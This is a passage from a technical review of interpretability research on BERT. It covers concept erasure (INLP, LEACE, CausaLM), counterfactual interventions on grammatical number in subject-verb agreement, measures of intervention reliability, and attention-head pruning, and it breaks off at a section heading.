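With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, dependency labels and fine parts of speech, in both settings. By the rules of amnesic probing, INLP therefore provided no evidence that BERT uses either property. For fine parts of speech, this contradicts the original 2021 study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in training the probes, which determine how many rounds INLP needs. In the unmasked setting, INLP removed 765 directions for fine parts of speech, compared with 585 in the original study.

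This result is partly due to the control, which removed more of the representation than INLP did. For dependency labels in the unmasked setting, INLP removed 779 directions, but many of them overlapped, so the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions it occupies) fell by 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this way, so removing 779 of them erased all 768 dimensions.

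Mean projection and LEACE avoid this problem because they remove no more directions than there are labels. Their random controls caused less than half a point of damage in every case, and targeted removal always caused more. All three properties therefore passed the random-direction control with both methods and in both settings.

The results therefore still support the conclusion that BERT's output layer uses information about dependencies and parts of speech, but most of the effects are smaller. For coarse parts of speech in the unmasked setting, targeted removal originally lowered performance by 28 points more than random removal. That gap is now 4 points with LEACE and 7 with mean projection. In the masked setting, it shrinks from 21 points to 6 or 8, depending on the method.

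When LEACE removes dependency labels, BERT predicts words with 86.82% accuracy, about 7 points below the random control. In the original experiment, accuracy fell 87 points to 7.05%, which suggested that BERT could barely predict words without the labels. The smaller LEACE difference is better evidence that BERT uses them, because random removal could reproduce almost all of the original drop.

Under LEACE, fine parts of speech now have the largest effect, with a gap of 23 points unmasked and 19 masked. This may be partly because they have more labels, which lets LEACE remove more directions. But there are almost as many dependency labels, and removing that information has a much smaller effect.

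After LEACE or mean projection, returning the gold labels raised unmasked accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties. After INLP, accuracy reached only 87.06% for dependency labels, which suggests that the newer methods did less unrelated damage. But the researchers had to alter the output layer for this test, and the altered layer predicted almost no words correctly until they retrained it. Some of the recovery must therefore come from retraining. Retraining the layer without returning the labels would help to separate the two effects.

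The contrast between function words and nouns also remained when LEACE removed coarse parts of speech. Accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners and 60 on conjunctions but did not fall on nouns or verbs. Particles, such as the "to" in "to open", had been among the worst affected in 2021 but showed no loss with LEACE. The percentages for individual categories suggest that some contained very few words, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

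Belrose and colleagues had already repeated part of the layer experiment in the unmasked setting. When they removed part of speech with LEACE, there was little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect was at layer 11, which agrees with the original finding. When they ran INLP, the effect peaked at layer 6, but INLP reduced the rank by 360, compared with 17 for LEACE. Neither group checked the original layer results for masked words in a comparable way.

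Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest types of name or phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable. They also say INLP gave no clear results for these properties. That is true of phrase boundaries, but removing types of name had lowered performance by 9 points more than the random control did in the unmasked setting. This result still rests on INLP alone. The re-run's figures come from a single run of each experiment, although the researchers report similar results from other runs.

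### Removing one property can damage another

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP often deletes the wrong information, because the probes it uses learn whatever helps predict a label, which can include features that only correlate with the property.

In the worked projection, suppose the first number encodes the property and the second encodes something else the model needs. Correct removal would turn (2, 1) into (0, 1), which requires a probe with the weight vector (1, 0). If the two numbers are correlated in the probe's training data, the probe may learn (0.8, 0.6) instead, and the projection then gives (0.24, −0.32), which reverses the sign of the second number.

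A word with the opposite value of the property, (−2, 1), becomes (−1.2, 1.6). Both words originally had 1 as their second number, but now their second numbers differ. A classifier that uses only the second number, and so never used the property, would now treat the two words differently. Its accuracy could fall, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the property.

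Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe that leaves the widest possible margin between two labels can learn such a mixed direction, even when the first number alone allows perfect accuracy. If the second number happens to match the label for the examples closest to the boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin. Repeated projections can then shrink the representation until nothing useful is left.

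They also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use a given property. One was based on RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture as BERT, and judged whether one sentence contradicted another. The property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". All the training examples had the same value for this property, so removing it should have made no difference. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance.

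The random-direction control cannot detect this error. Random directions seldom match the useful features that a probe picks up because they correlate with the property, so INLP can do more damage than random removal even if the model never used the property.

The gold-label control is a more relevant test of whether INLP deleted other useful information. If it did, returning only the removed label, such as part of speech, should not fully restore accuracy. Returning dependency labels did not fully restore it, which suggests that INLP had deleted other useful information in that case. Full recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else useful was lost, since the output layer may learn to compensate during retraining.

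LEACE reduces the problem because it removes few directions and does not depend on which solution a probe learns. In one test, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, where gender and profession are correlated. A classifier for the person's profession still reached 77.3% accuracy, down from 79.3% before the removal.

LEACE removes everything that differs on average between the property's labels. For example, a typical determiner is a much more common word than a typical noun, so if BERT's representations also encode how common a word is, removing part of speech will remove some of that information too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that LEACE's guarantee covers only the dataset as a whole. The averages for the property's labels can match across all examples but still differ among examples with the same task label.

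A variant called SPLINCE protects information the task needs by preserving the covariance between the representations and the task label. It is difficult to apply to BERT's original task of predicting masked words, because the label is the word itself. A word largely determines its part of speech, so an edit cannot fully preserve information about the word while removing its part of speech.

This overlap also limits what we can conclude from the final-layer experiments. For BERT to predict "the", its final representation must differ from those that lead to nouns. Deleting the average difference makes "the" harder to predict whether or not BERT has a general category of determiners. The re-run is therefore good evidence that the output layer depends on linear differences between parts of speech, but weaker evidence that BERT uses parts of speech as abstract categories.

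### Retraining BERT to forget a concept

Another approach is to train the property out of the model. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, wanted to know how far a concept such as adjectives or gender affects a classifier built on BERT. They continued training a copy of BERT on its original tasks and added a penalty for retaining the concept. In simplified form, the training loss is

L = L_words + L_next sentence + L_control − λ L_removed

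The first two terms are the losses for BERT's original training tasks. L_removed is the loss of a small classifier trained to recognise the unwanted concept, for example whether a masked word is an adjective. The classifier learns to lower this loss while BERT learns to raise it, and λ sets how strongly BERT is trained to do so. L_control is the corresponding loss for a related concept that BERT should keep, so BERT learns to lower it.

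The control concept matters because concepts in real text are correlated. An article about a controversial politician may contain both the politician's name and many negative adjectives. If training BERT to remove information about the adjectives also removed information about the politician, a change in the predicted sentiment could come from either loss. The researcher has to decide in advance which related concepts to preserve as controls.

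Feder and colleagues then trained one classifier on the original BERT and another on the altered copy. They estimated the concept's effect as the average absolute difference between the two classifiers' probabilities. To check such estimates, they built datasets that included edited versions of the texts, such as "It's a table" for "It's a lovely table". They report that their method can estimate a concept's true effect on a BERT-based classifier.

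This approach reveals less about the original BERT than amnesic probing does. The altered copy has different weights and its own classifier, which may have learned to rely on other clues. Elazar and colleagues rejected such retraining because they wanted to examine the original model, and because earlier work had found that retraining leaves some of the information behind. Kumar and colleagues found something similar with RoBERTa, where this kind of training reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation words but did not eliminate it.

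### A check against human-edited reviews

Texts edited by people can test these methods independently. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked people to change one aspect of each while leaving the rest alone. For example, a writer might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but keep a complaint about a rude waiter. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts that vary in food, service, ambiance or noise.

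For a classifier *N*, the effect of an edit is the difference between its outputs:

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review)

Editing the input text and measuring the change in BERT's prediction requires no access to the model's representations. Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to predict the ratings of restaurant reviews, from one to five stars. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84 stars by which human ratings rose. Changing the description of the noise from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by only 0.75 stars.

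The researchers then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of each edit without seeing the edited text. The benchmark included INLP, CausaLM and a simple baseline that used a real review in place of the edited one. If the edited review was supposed to describe bad food and good service, the baseline took any real review that did so and compared BERT's output for it with the output for the original review.

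This baseline gave the best estimates overall. INLP matched it only on a measure that scores the predicted direction of an effect and ignores its size. CausaLM did not beat the baseline on any measure. Abraham and colleagues suggest that INLP may have done relatively well because it works on the original model, while CausaLM trains a new one.

The comparison put both removal methods, INLP and CausaLM, at a disadvantage, because the baseline used predicted labels for every aspect and information about what the edit would change, which they lacked. The benchmark also concerns sentiment in a fine-tuned model, so it does not directly test the grammatical results from amnesic probing. It does show that deleting a concept from the representations can be a poor substitute for changing it in the text, even when the concept is as simple as whether the food is good or bad.

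*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a way to explain a classifier by training a second model to imitate the classifier's responses to both original and approximately edited texts. This training requires suitable edits, which INLP and CausaLM do not need.

INLP and CausaLM can only delete a concept, so they can estimate how BERT's rating would change if a review no longer mentioned the food, but not how it would change if the review called the food good instead of bad. Estimating that second effect inside the model requires a counterfactual intervention, which switches the concept to another value.

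## How BERT uses grammatical number to choose a verb form

Grammatical number in subject-verb agreement is the best-established example of a property that BERT uses. In English, the subject's number determines the form of a present-tense verb, so researchers can predict how changing the number encoded in BERT's representations should affect its choice of verb. Erasing the subject's number should make BERT choose between "opens" and "open" at chance, and switching it should make BERT choose the wrong form. Experiments have produced both effects.

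### The agreement task

In the agreement task, BERT succeeds on "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door" if it gives "opens" a higher probability than "open". Linguists call "keys" an *attractor*, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number and can cause the verb to agree with it instead.

"Open" and "opens" are forms of the same verb, so the information that a sentence is about opening a door does not help BERT choose between them. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT on Wikipedia sentences, about 70% of which had singular subjects. A model without information about number could therefore be right about 70% of the time by always choosing the singular form. BERT chose the right form 98.62% of the time, so it must have had information about number.

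Words other than the subject can also indicate which verb form is needed. A determiner such as "these" marks number, and in "The boy [MASK] a student", the singular "a student" shows that the missing verb is singular. For this reason, Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, left out "is" and "are" when testing BERT on natural sentences.

Goldberg tested BERT-base on about 29,600 Wikipedia sentences with one to four attractors. All the nouns between the subject and verb had the opposite number to the subject, so matching the verb to the nearest noun before it would have failed every time. BERT-base chose the right verb form 96% to 97% of the time, regardless of the number of attractors. On sentences built from templates, its accuracy was 100% for simple sentences, 89% when a clause such as "that the cats chase" separated the subject and verb, and 85% when a phrase such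 as "near the glasses" did.

Bacon and Regier (2019), in *Does BERT agree?*, tested four kinds of agreement across 26 languages and found that BERT filled the gap correctly in 94.3% of cases. Accuracy fell slightly as the distance between the two agreeing words grew.

### Agreement between unfamiliar words

BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so it may have seen many of the test sentences or similar sequences of words. Goldberg therefore also tested it on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same kind. BERT-base still scored 83%, which Goldberg took as a sign of real syntactic generalisation. But only 72 of the 383 test pairs contained an attractor.

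In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) ran a larger test, with 10,000 nonsense sentences for each of nine templates. One example is "The gift in the origins reflects". They used only determiners that do not reveal number, such as "the" and "my", and gave every intervening noun the opposite number to the subject. Half the subjects were singular, so guessing would score 50%.

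When the subject and verb were in the same clause with no attractor between them, BERT did almost as well on nonsense as on meaningful sentences. The one exception was sentences like "The boy knows the girls play", where accuracy fell unless "that" introduced the second clause. Without "that", BERT may have treated "the girls" as the object of "knows".

With an attractor, BERT's accuracy on nonsense sentences fell close to 50%, so it was no longer reliably matching the verb to the subject. It was not always matching the verb to the attractor either, because that would have scored zero. BERT did better on Goldberg's nonsense sentences, which kept the function words of the originals. Those words may have helped by supplying other clues to number.

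In a second experiment, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau replaced one word at a time in Wikipedia sentences, always with a word of the same category and number. Replacing the subject or the attractor had little effect. Replacing the verb or the words just before it could hurt BERT's performance much more, even when those words belonged to a separate clause that should not affect agreement. They conclude that BERT's success depends partly on word sequences it could have memorised. BERT also often did better on Wikipedia sentences than on meaningful sentences written for the test.

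In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) asked 270 people to choose the more acceptable of two sentences that differed only in the verb form. Like BERT, the participants made more errors on meaningless sentences, especially when there was an attractor. BERT's accuracy generally fell further than theirs on meaningless sentences, but they had more trouble than BERT with some complex sentences that had no attractor. Sensitivity to meaning therefore doesn't show that a reader or a model lacks a rule of agreement, though BERT applies the rule less consistently than people do.

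### Erasing number at the noun and at the verb

BERT's accuracy on the task shows that it has information about number, but not where in the network that information matters. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues found where it matters using INLP, which removes one probe direction after another. They erased number from either the subject noun or the masked verb at a single layer, then let the rest of BERT-base run as usual. The test sentences came from Wikipedia. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points, where layer 0 is the word-piece vectors.

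| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the noun | 32 | 32 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

A loss of about 30 points is the most that removing number should cause. If about 70% of subjects are singular, as in the sample that Canby and colleagues drew from the same collection, that loss takes BERT from near-perfect accuracy to the accuracy of always choosing the singular. Removing equally many random directions lowered accuracy by 6 points at the noun and 3 at the verb in layer 0, and by at most 1 point in any later layer. The small loss from removing number at the verb in layer 0 is therefore not evidence that BERT uses number there.

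Up to layer 8, erasing number at the noun harms BERT's prediction because other tokens still depend on the noun for it. From layer 9 onwards, erasing it there has no effect because the information has already passed to other tokens. If the researchers erase number at the verb in an early layer, later layers restore it from the rest of the sentence. From layer 9, they no longer fully restore it, and the loss reaches 29 points at layer 10. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, though they concede that their method cannot identify the exact layers.

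At layers 9 to 12, BERT encodes the noun's number but doesn't use it to choose the verb form. A linear probe can read the number almost perfectly at these layers, but erasing it there makes no difference to the verb.

### Separate directions for nouns and verbs

Lasri and colleagues tested whether BERT represents number in the same way for nouns and verbs by comparing the weight vectors of probes trained on nouns with those of probes trained on visible verbs. The two sets pointed in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and were close to perpendicular in later layers. The opposition may arise because some words, such as "hit", are both singular nouns and plural verbs. The vectors for masked verbs lined up with those for visible verbs from layer 6 onwards.

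If two directions are perpendicular, removing one leaves the other intact. Let *n* be the direction for noun number and *v* the direction for verb number, both of length one, with n · v = 0. After projecting out *v*,

n · h′ = n · (h − (v · h) v) = n · h

so the noun's number is as easy to read as before. BERT's predictions agreed with this. Erasing the verb directions from the noun did not harm agreement, and neither did erasing the noun directions from the masked verb.

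This cross-test is a stricter control than random directions because the harmless directions came from the same procedure and the same property, and differed only in the kind of word the probes were trained on. General damage from INLP is therefore unlikely to explain the losses in the table. The test does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection that INLP may delete correlated properties, because it would not detect a property that correlates with number only among nouns.

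Lasri and colleagues also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together. It predicted number perfectly from both. Erasing the directions it used harmed agreement when they were erased at the noun, but had little effect at the verb. Even a perfect probe can therefore find directions that a model does not use, while the model uses other directions for the same property.

### How number travels between the words

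Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between tokens by setting attention weights to zero in all 12 heads. If *i* is the position of the verb and *j* that of the noun, setting α_ij = 0 stops the verb from taking information directly from the noun. Setting α_ij = 0 for every *i* stops all tokens from doing so.

Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect. Blocking the direct route from the noun to the verb over many layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and layers 6 to 10 accounted for nearly all of that drop. Blocking all attention to the noun lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, with the largest drop when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other tokens.

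The experiment is good evidence that BERT gets number mainly from the noun, but missing number information cannot explain the whole 40-point loss, which is larger than a model would suffer by always choosing the singular. Blocking attention to the noun also hides its meaning and its role in the sentence, and BERT may then have matched the verb to another noun.

### Pushing a representation across the boundary

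Erasing information about number can at most make BERT guess the verb form. With a counterfactual intervention, researchers can test a more demanding prediction, that BERT will change its answer in a particular direction. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for such interventions, called AlterRep, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*.

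AlterRep starts from the directions w₁, …, w_m that INLP finds, which are perpendicular to one another and have length one. It splits a representation into the part that INLP would keep, h_N, and the part along these directions:

h = h_N + Σ_i (w_i · h) w_i

The sign of w_i · h determines on which side of probe *i*'s boundary the representation lies. AlterRep leaves h_N alone and gives every term in the sum the same chosen sign:

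h⁺ = h_N + α Σ_i |w_i · h| w_i

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ_i |w_i · h| w_i

All the probes then assign h⁺ to one value of the property and h⁻ to the other, whatever the original value was. The number α sets the size of the change. With α = 1, a representation that has to cross the boundary ends up at its mirror image on the other side.

In the earlier example, h = (2, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), so w · h = 2.2. The part along *w* is (1.76, 1.32), and h_N is (0.24, −0.32). Suppose the positive side means singular. To make the representation plural, AlterRep with α = 1 computes

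h⁻ = (0.24, −0.32) − (1.76, 1.32) = (−1.52, −1.64)

and w · h⁻ = −2.2. INLP would have stopped at (0.24, −0.32), on the boundary itself. With α = 4, the value that Ravfogel and colleagues used, the result is (−6.80, −5.60), and w · h⁻ = −8.8.

### Which noun counts as the subject

Ravfogel and colleagues switched information that determines which noun the verb should agree with, rather than number itself. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", "the officers love" is a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun. The masked verb is outside it and should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, BERT should make it agree with "officers" instead.

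The researchers trained INLP's probes to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, using five types of clause. All the verbs in this training data were in the past tense, which looks the same in the singular and the plural here, so that the directions would not pick up verb agreement. For comparison, the data also included sentences with similar words but no relative clause. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The researchers kept eight directions and used them to alter the representation at [MASK], one layer at a time. They then measured

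P(error) = p(wrong form) / [p(wrong form) + p(right form)]

for the verbs "is" and "are". They made three predictions:

- When the two nouns differ in number, marking the verb as inside the clause should raise the probability of error, and marking it as outside should lower it.
- When both nouns have the same number, or the sentence has no relative clause, neither change should matter.
- If BERT has a general category of relative clauses, directions learned from one type should also work on the others.

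The first prediction held in part, and only in the middle layers. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Marking it as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, a change within the margin of error. BERT's original probability of error was only 8%, so it had little room to fall. Among the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking the verb as outside the clause lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points.

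The second prediction also held, since the control sentences showed no significant change. Directions learned from one type of clause had a similar but smaller effect on other types, so the representation seems partly general and partly specific to each clause type. Ten sets of random directions, used as a further control, caused only very small changes that did not fit the predictions. BERT-large gave similar results in its middle layers.

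Probes detected whether a word was inside a relative clause with more than 90% accuracy at every layer from 1 to 12, but altering this information had the predicted effect only around layers 5 to 8. Even when it was altered at those layers, BERT usually chose the right verb. BERT may have other ways of finding the subject, or the eight directions may have captured only part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that finding no effect is weak evidence that BERT doesn't use the information, because AlterRep changes only linear information and BERT's layers are nonlinear.

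### Switching the number of the subject

The effect was much larger when Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, switched number directly. They trained INLP's probes on the subjects of sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and reversed each representation along eight directions:

h̃ = h − α Σ_i (w_i · h) w_i

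Here α = 1 erases grammatical number and α = 2 gives the mirror image. The main results use α = 5, which has the same effect as α = 4 in AlterRep when a representation has to change sides. In the worked example, α = 5 again gives (−6.80, −5.60).

BERT-base chose correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7% of sentences. After Hao and Linzen switched the grammatical number encoded in the representations of all tokens at layer 8, it chose the wrong form in 84.6%. If the switch had only damaged the representations, BERT would be expected to choose correctly about half the time. An error rate this high means that BERT treated singular subjects as plural and plural subjects as singular.

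Where the intervention had to take place depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" reveals the subject's number. Switching that one token in any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular, which gives BERT a second clue. Switching the subject alone had no effect, and neither did switching the subject and "admires" together.

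Hao and Linzen conclude that a second clue causes BERT to spread information about number over several tokens. But the last result may instead have occurred because the intervention left the number of "admires" unchanged. Hao and Linzen applied directions learned from subject nouns to this verb, and Lasri and colleagues had found that noun directions have little effect on verbs.

The intervention had no effect in layers 10 to 12 when it used directions learned from nouns. When Hao and Linzen instead learned the directions from the verb's position and applied them there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. Two independent experiments, one erasing number and the other switching it, therefore both indicate that by the last layers, the number information that determines the verb form is at the verb's position, and that BERT encodes it in different directions there than at the noun.

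Hao and Linzen repeated their main experiment on 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting weights and got similar results. They also checked for side effects by altering the representations of words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions. This did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, while altering representations along eight random directions raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 53 on average. But the intervention multiplies a representation's existing component along the number directions, and that component may be very small for words without number, so the check does not establish that the intervention preserves the other properties of nouns.

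These results support a strong conclusion, but only about sentences that follow a few templates. Hao and Linzen note that word associations or context might influence the verb in more natural text. None of the interventions on number used nonsense sentences, so it is still unknown whether BERT fails on those because it does not represent the subject's number properly or because the number does not reach the verb.

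### Measuring completeness and selectivity

An intervention on number supports a claim about number only if it changes number fully and changes little else. Canby and colleagues call these requirements *completeness* and *selectivity*. They measure both with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the intervention. The intervention targets the subject's number, as BERT represents it at [MASK]. It should not change the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door".

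In natural text, these two properties can be correlated, which could mislead a probe. Canby and colleagues removed the correlation from the data for the validation probes but left it in the data for the interventions, because researchers usually cannot remove it.

Let *P̂* be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the intervention, and *P\** the probabilities it should give. The distance between them, δ, is the total variation distance, which for two values is the difference between the probabilities of either value. For a counterfactual intervention, *P\** gives the new value a probability of 1, and

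completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P\*)

If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a switch to plural, completeness is 0.9. For a removal method, *P\** gives all *k* values the same probability, and

completeness = 1 − [k / (k − 1)] δ(P̂, P\*)

If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after grammatical number is removed, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Selectivity compares the validation probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the intervention:

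selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where *m* is the largest distance possible from the original probabilities. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, δ is 0.3, *m* is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67.

An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective, and one that destroys everything else may be complete. To penalise both, Canby and colleagues define *reliability* as the harmonic mean of completeness *C* and selectivity *S*:

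reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

This value is low if either *C* or *S* is low.

### Six interventions compared

Besides INLP and AlterRep, the comparison included RLACE, another method for removing linear information, and three gradient-based methods. A gradient-based method trains a nonlinear probe and calculates how a small change in each of the 768 numbers would affect the probe's loss for the desired value. It then moves the representation so as to reduce that loss. The simplest version, FGSM, takes one step:

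h′ = h − ε · sign(∇_h loss(probe(h), desired value))

Every number with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount, ε. To make h = (2, 1) plural for a linear probe with w = (0.8, 0.6), both numbers have to fall. With ε = 1.6, the result is h′ = (0.4, −0.6), which is just across the boundary because w · h′ = −0.04. PGD takes many smaller steps and keeps every number within ε of its original value, and AutoAttack combines several such procedures. The actual probe is nonlinear, unlike the one in this example, so these methods can change information that AlterRep misses.

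Each method has a setting for the strength of the intervention. The table gives the results in BERT's last layer at the setting with the highest reliability.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, switches number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, switches number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, switches number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
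| PGD | Nonlinear, switches number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, but the gradient-based methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. INLP and RLACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent the relevant information less linearly in its earlier layers. Hao and Linzen's linear method succeeded in layers 0 to 6, but this is consistent with that suggestion because they switched number at the subject, while Canby and colleagues intervened only at [MASK].

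More complete interventions also tended to change BERT's choice of verb more. At most settings, AlterRep in the last layer reduced accuracy from 98.62% to almost zero. This is consistent with the 7.6% accuracy that Hao and Linzen found at layer 12, although the two experiments used different sentences.

A selectivity of 0.72 means that even the best method in the last layer disturbed information about the other noun. Selectivity measures only this effect, so an intervention with a high score could still have changed the verb's tense or meaning. No method was reliable in every layer, and the scores apply to one property in one model.

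### Representations that BERT never produces

INLP and AlterRep used the same probes in this comparison, but INLP's completeness was 0.33 and AlterRep's was 1.00. Canby and colleagues attribute the difference to INLP's goal of removing number, where AlterRep switches it. Switching the number of "boy" corresponds to the same sentence with "boys". English has no form of "boy" without number, so the validation probes have never received a representation of such a noun, and their outputs may be arbitrary.

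The argument also makes the low scores weaker evidence against INLP. Suppose a removal method worked perfectly and the validation probe fell back on how common each number was in its training data. The probe would give "singular" a probability of about 0.7, and the formula would give a completeness of only 0.6. Canby and colleagues reply that the probe was never trained on such representations, so there is no reason to expect that output. But there is no particular reason to expect 0.5 either. INLP also removes only linear information, while the validation probes were nonlinear, and its completeness was higher when measured with linear probes. The comparison did not include LEACE or mean projection.

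Like the validation probes, BERT never received representations without number during training, so it may be reacting partly to their unfamiliarity. The 30-point losses that Lasri and colleagues measured are easier to trust because removing random directions, or directions from the wrong kind of word, caused almost no loss.

Switching can also create representations that BERT would never produce. In the worked example, AlterRep with α = 4 turned a vector of length 2.2 into one of length 8.8. In BERT, the distortion is smaller relative to the whole vector because the method changes only 8 of 768 dimensions, but the new values along those 8 may lie far outside the normal range. Ravfogel and colleagues saw signs of this in control sentences, which the intervention should not have affected. Errors in these sentences rose at α = 8 and, to a lesser degree, at α = 6, but not at α = 4.

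One way to reduce the problem is to run BERT on "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door" and copy a representation from that run into the original sentence. BERT can certainly produce the copied representation, but the other tokens would still come from a sentence about one boy. Canby and colleagues distinguish such interchange interventions from the methods they tested, because interchange interventions need pairs of inputs that differ only in the target property.

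## Which attention heads and layers BERT can lose

Unlike most of the interventions described so far, pruning removes parts of the network itself, such as attention heads or feed-forward blocks. If the predictions stay the same, they did not require the removed parts, and researchers can study the remaining parts for clues about what the task requires. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often almost as accurate after 40% or more of their heads are removed. But the remaining heads differ from copy to copy, and studying them has revealed little about which knowledge BERT uses.

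### Scoring and removing heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave every head a switch, ξ_h. The heads in a layer add their contributions together, so the layer's attention output becomes

attention output = Σ_h ξ_h Att_h(x)

Here Att_h(x) is the contribution of head *h*. Setting ξ_h to 1 leaves the head alone, and setting it to 0 removes it.

In a BERT-base model fine-tuned for natural language inference, removing each of the 144 attention heads in turn usually made little difference to accuracy and sometimes raised it. Reducing one layer at a time to its single best head lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 points, and none of these layer reductions caused a statistically significant change.

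These tests do not show how many heads BERT can lose at once, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked the heads by an importance score:

I_h = average of |∂L/∂ξ_h| = average of |Att_h(x) · ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|

*L* is the model's loss on one example, and the derivative measures how quickly the loss changes as the switch moves. Suppose a head contributes (2, 1) and the gradient of the loss is (0.1, −0.3). Their dot product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so removing the head should raise the loss by about 0.1. On another example the dot product might be +0.1. Without the absolute value, the two would cancel and the head would seem irrelevant to both examples.

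One forward and one backward pass give every head's score for an example. However, each score is based on the assumptions that the loss changes at a constant rate as the head's switch goes from 1 to 0, and that every other head stays in place.

The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Compute I_h for every head on the training data or a sample of it.
2. Rescale the scores within each layer.
3. Remove the 10% of heads with the lowest scores.
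4. Measure accuracy without retraining, then remove the next 10%.

Removing up to 40% of BERT's attention heads did not noticeably harm its accuracy on natural language inference, but removing more reduced it sharply. The limit was about 60% for classifying sentiment and 50% for recognising paraphrases or judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. BERT could manage with only one head in any single layer, but not in all layers at once.

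### The heads that seemed to track semantic roles

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, found that BERT could do without heads that seemed to have a recognisable function. They searched the original BERT-base for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, using 473 sentences from FrameNet, a database in which annotators have marked these links. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "agitated" is linked to "he". Two of the 144 heads gave such links an average attention weight of about 0.2, above the 99th percentile for all heads.

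Kovaleva and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and disabled one head at a time. Disabling either of the two heads did not lower accuracy on any task. They concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this semantic information.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that neither head's attention pattern was necessary for these tasks. To disable a head, the researchers gave every token the same attention weight, so the head still passed on an average of the whole input. They also disabled the two heads separately, so each could have made up for the loss of the other. A high attention weight does not by itself prove that a head carries information about semantic roles.

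Two other heads did matter for judging how similar two sentences are and for deciding whether one implies the other. In the inputs that Kovaleva and colleagues inspected, these heads gave high weights to words that occurred in both sentences. The models may therefore have solved these tasks partly by comparing the sentences word by word.

Disabling some heads even improved accuracy. On RTE, a small inference dataset, disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points. This gain may not recur in another fine-tuned copy. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) reports a standard deviation of 3.6 points across five runs of fine-tuning the full model on RTE.

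### Which parts survive across tasks and random seeds

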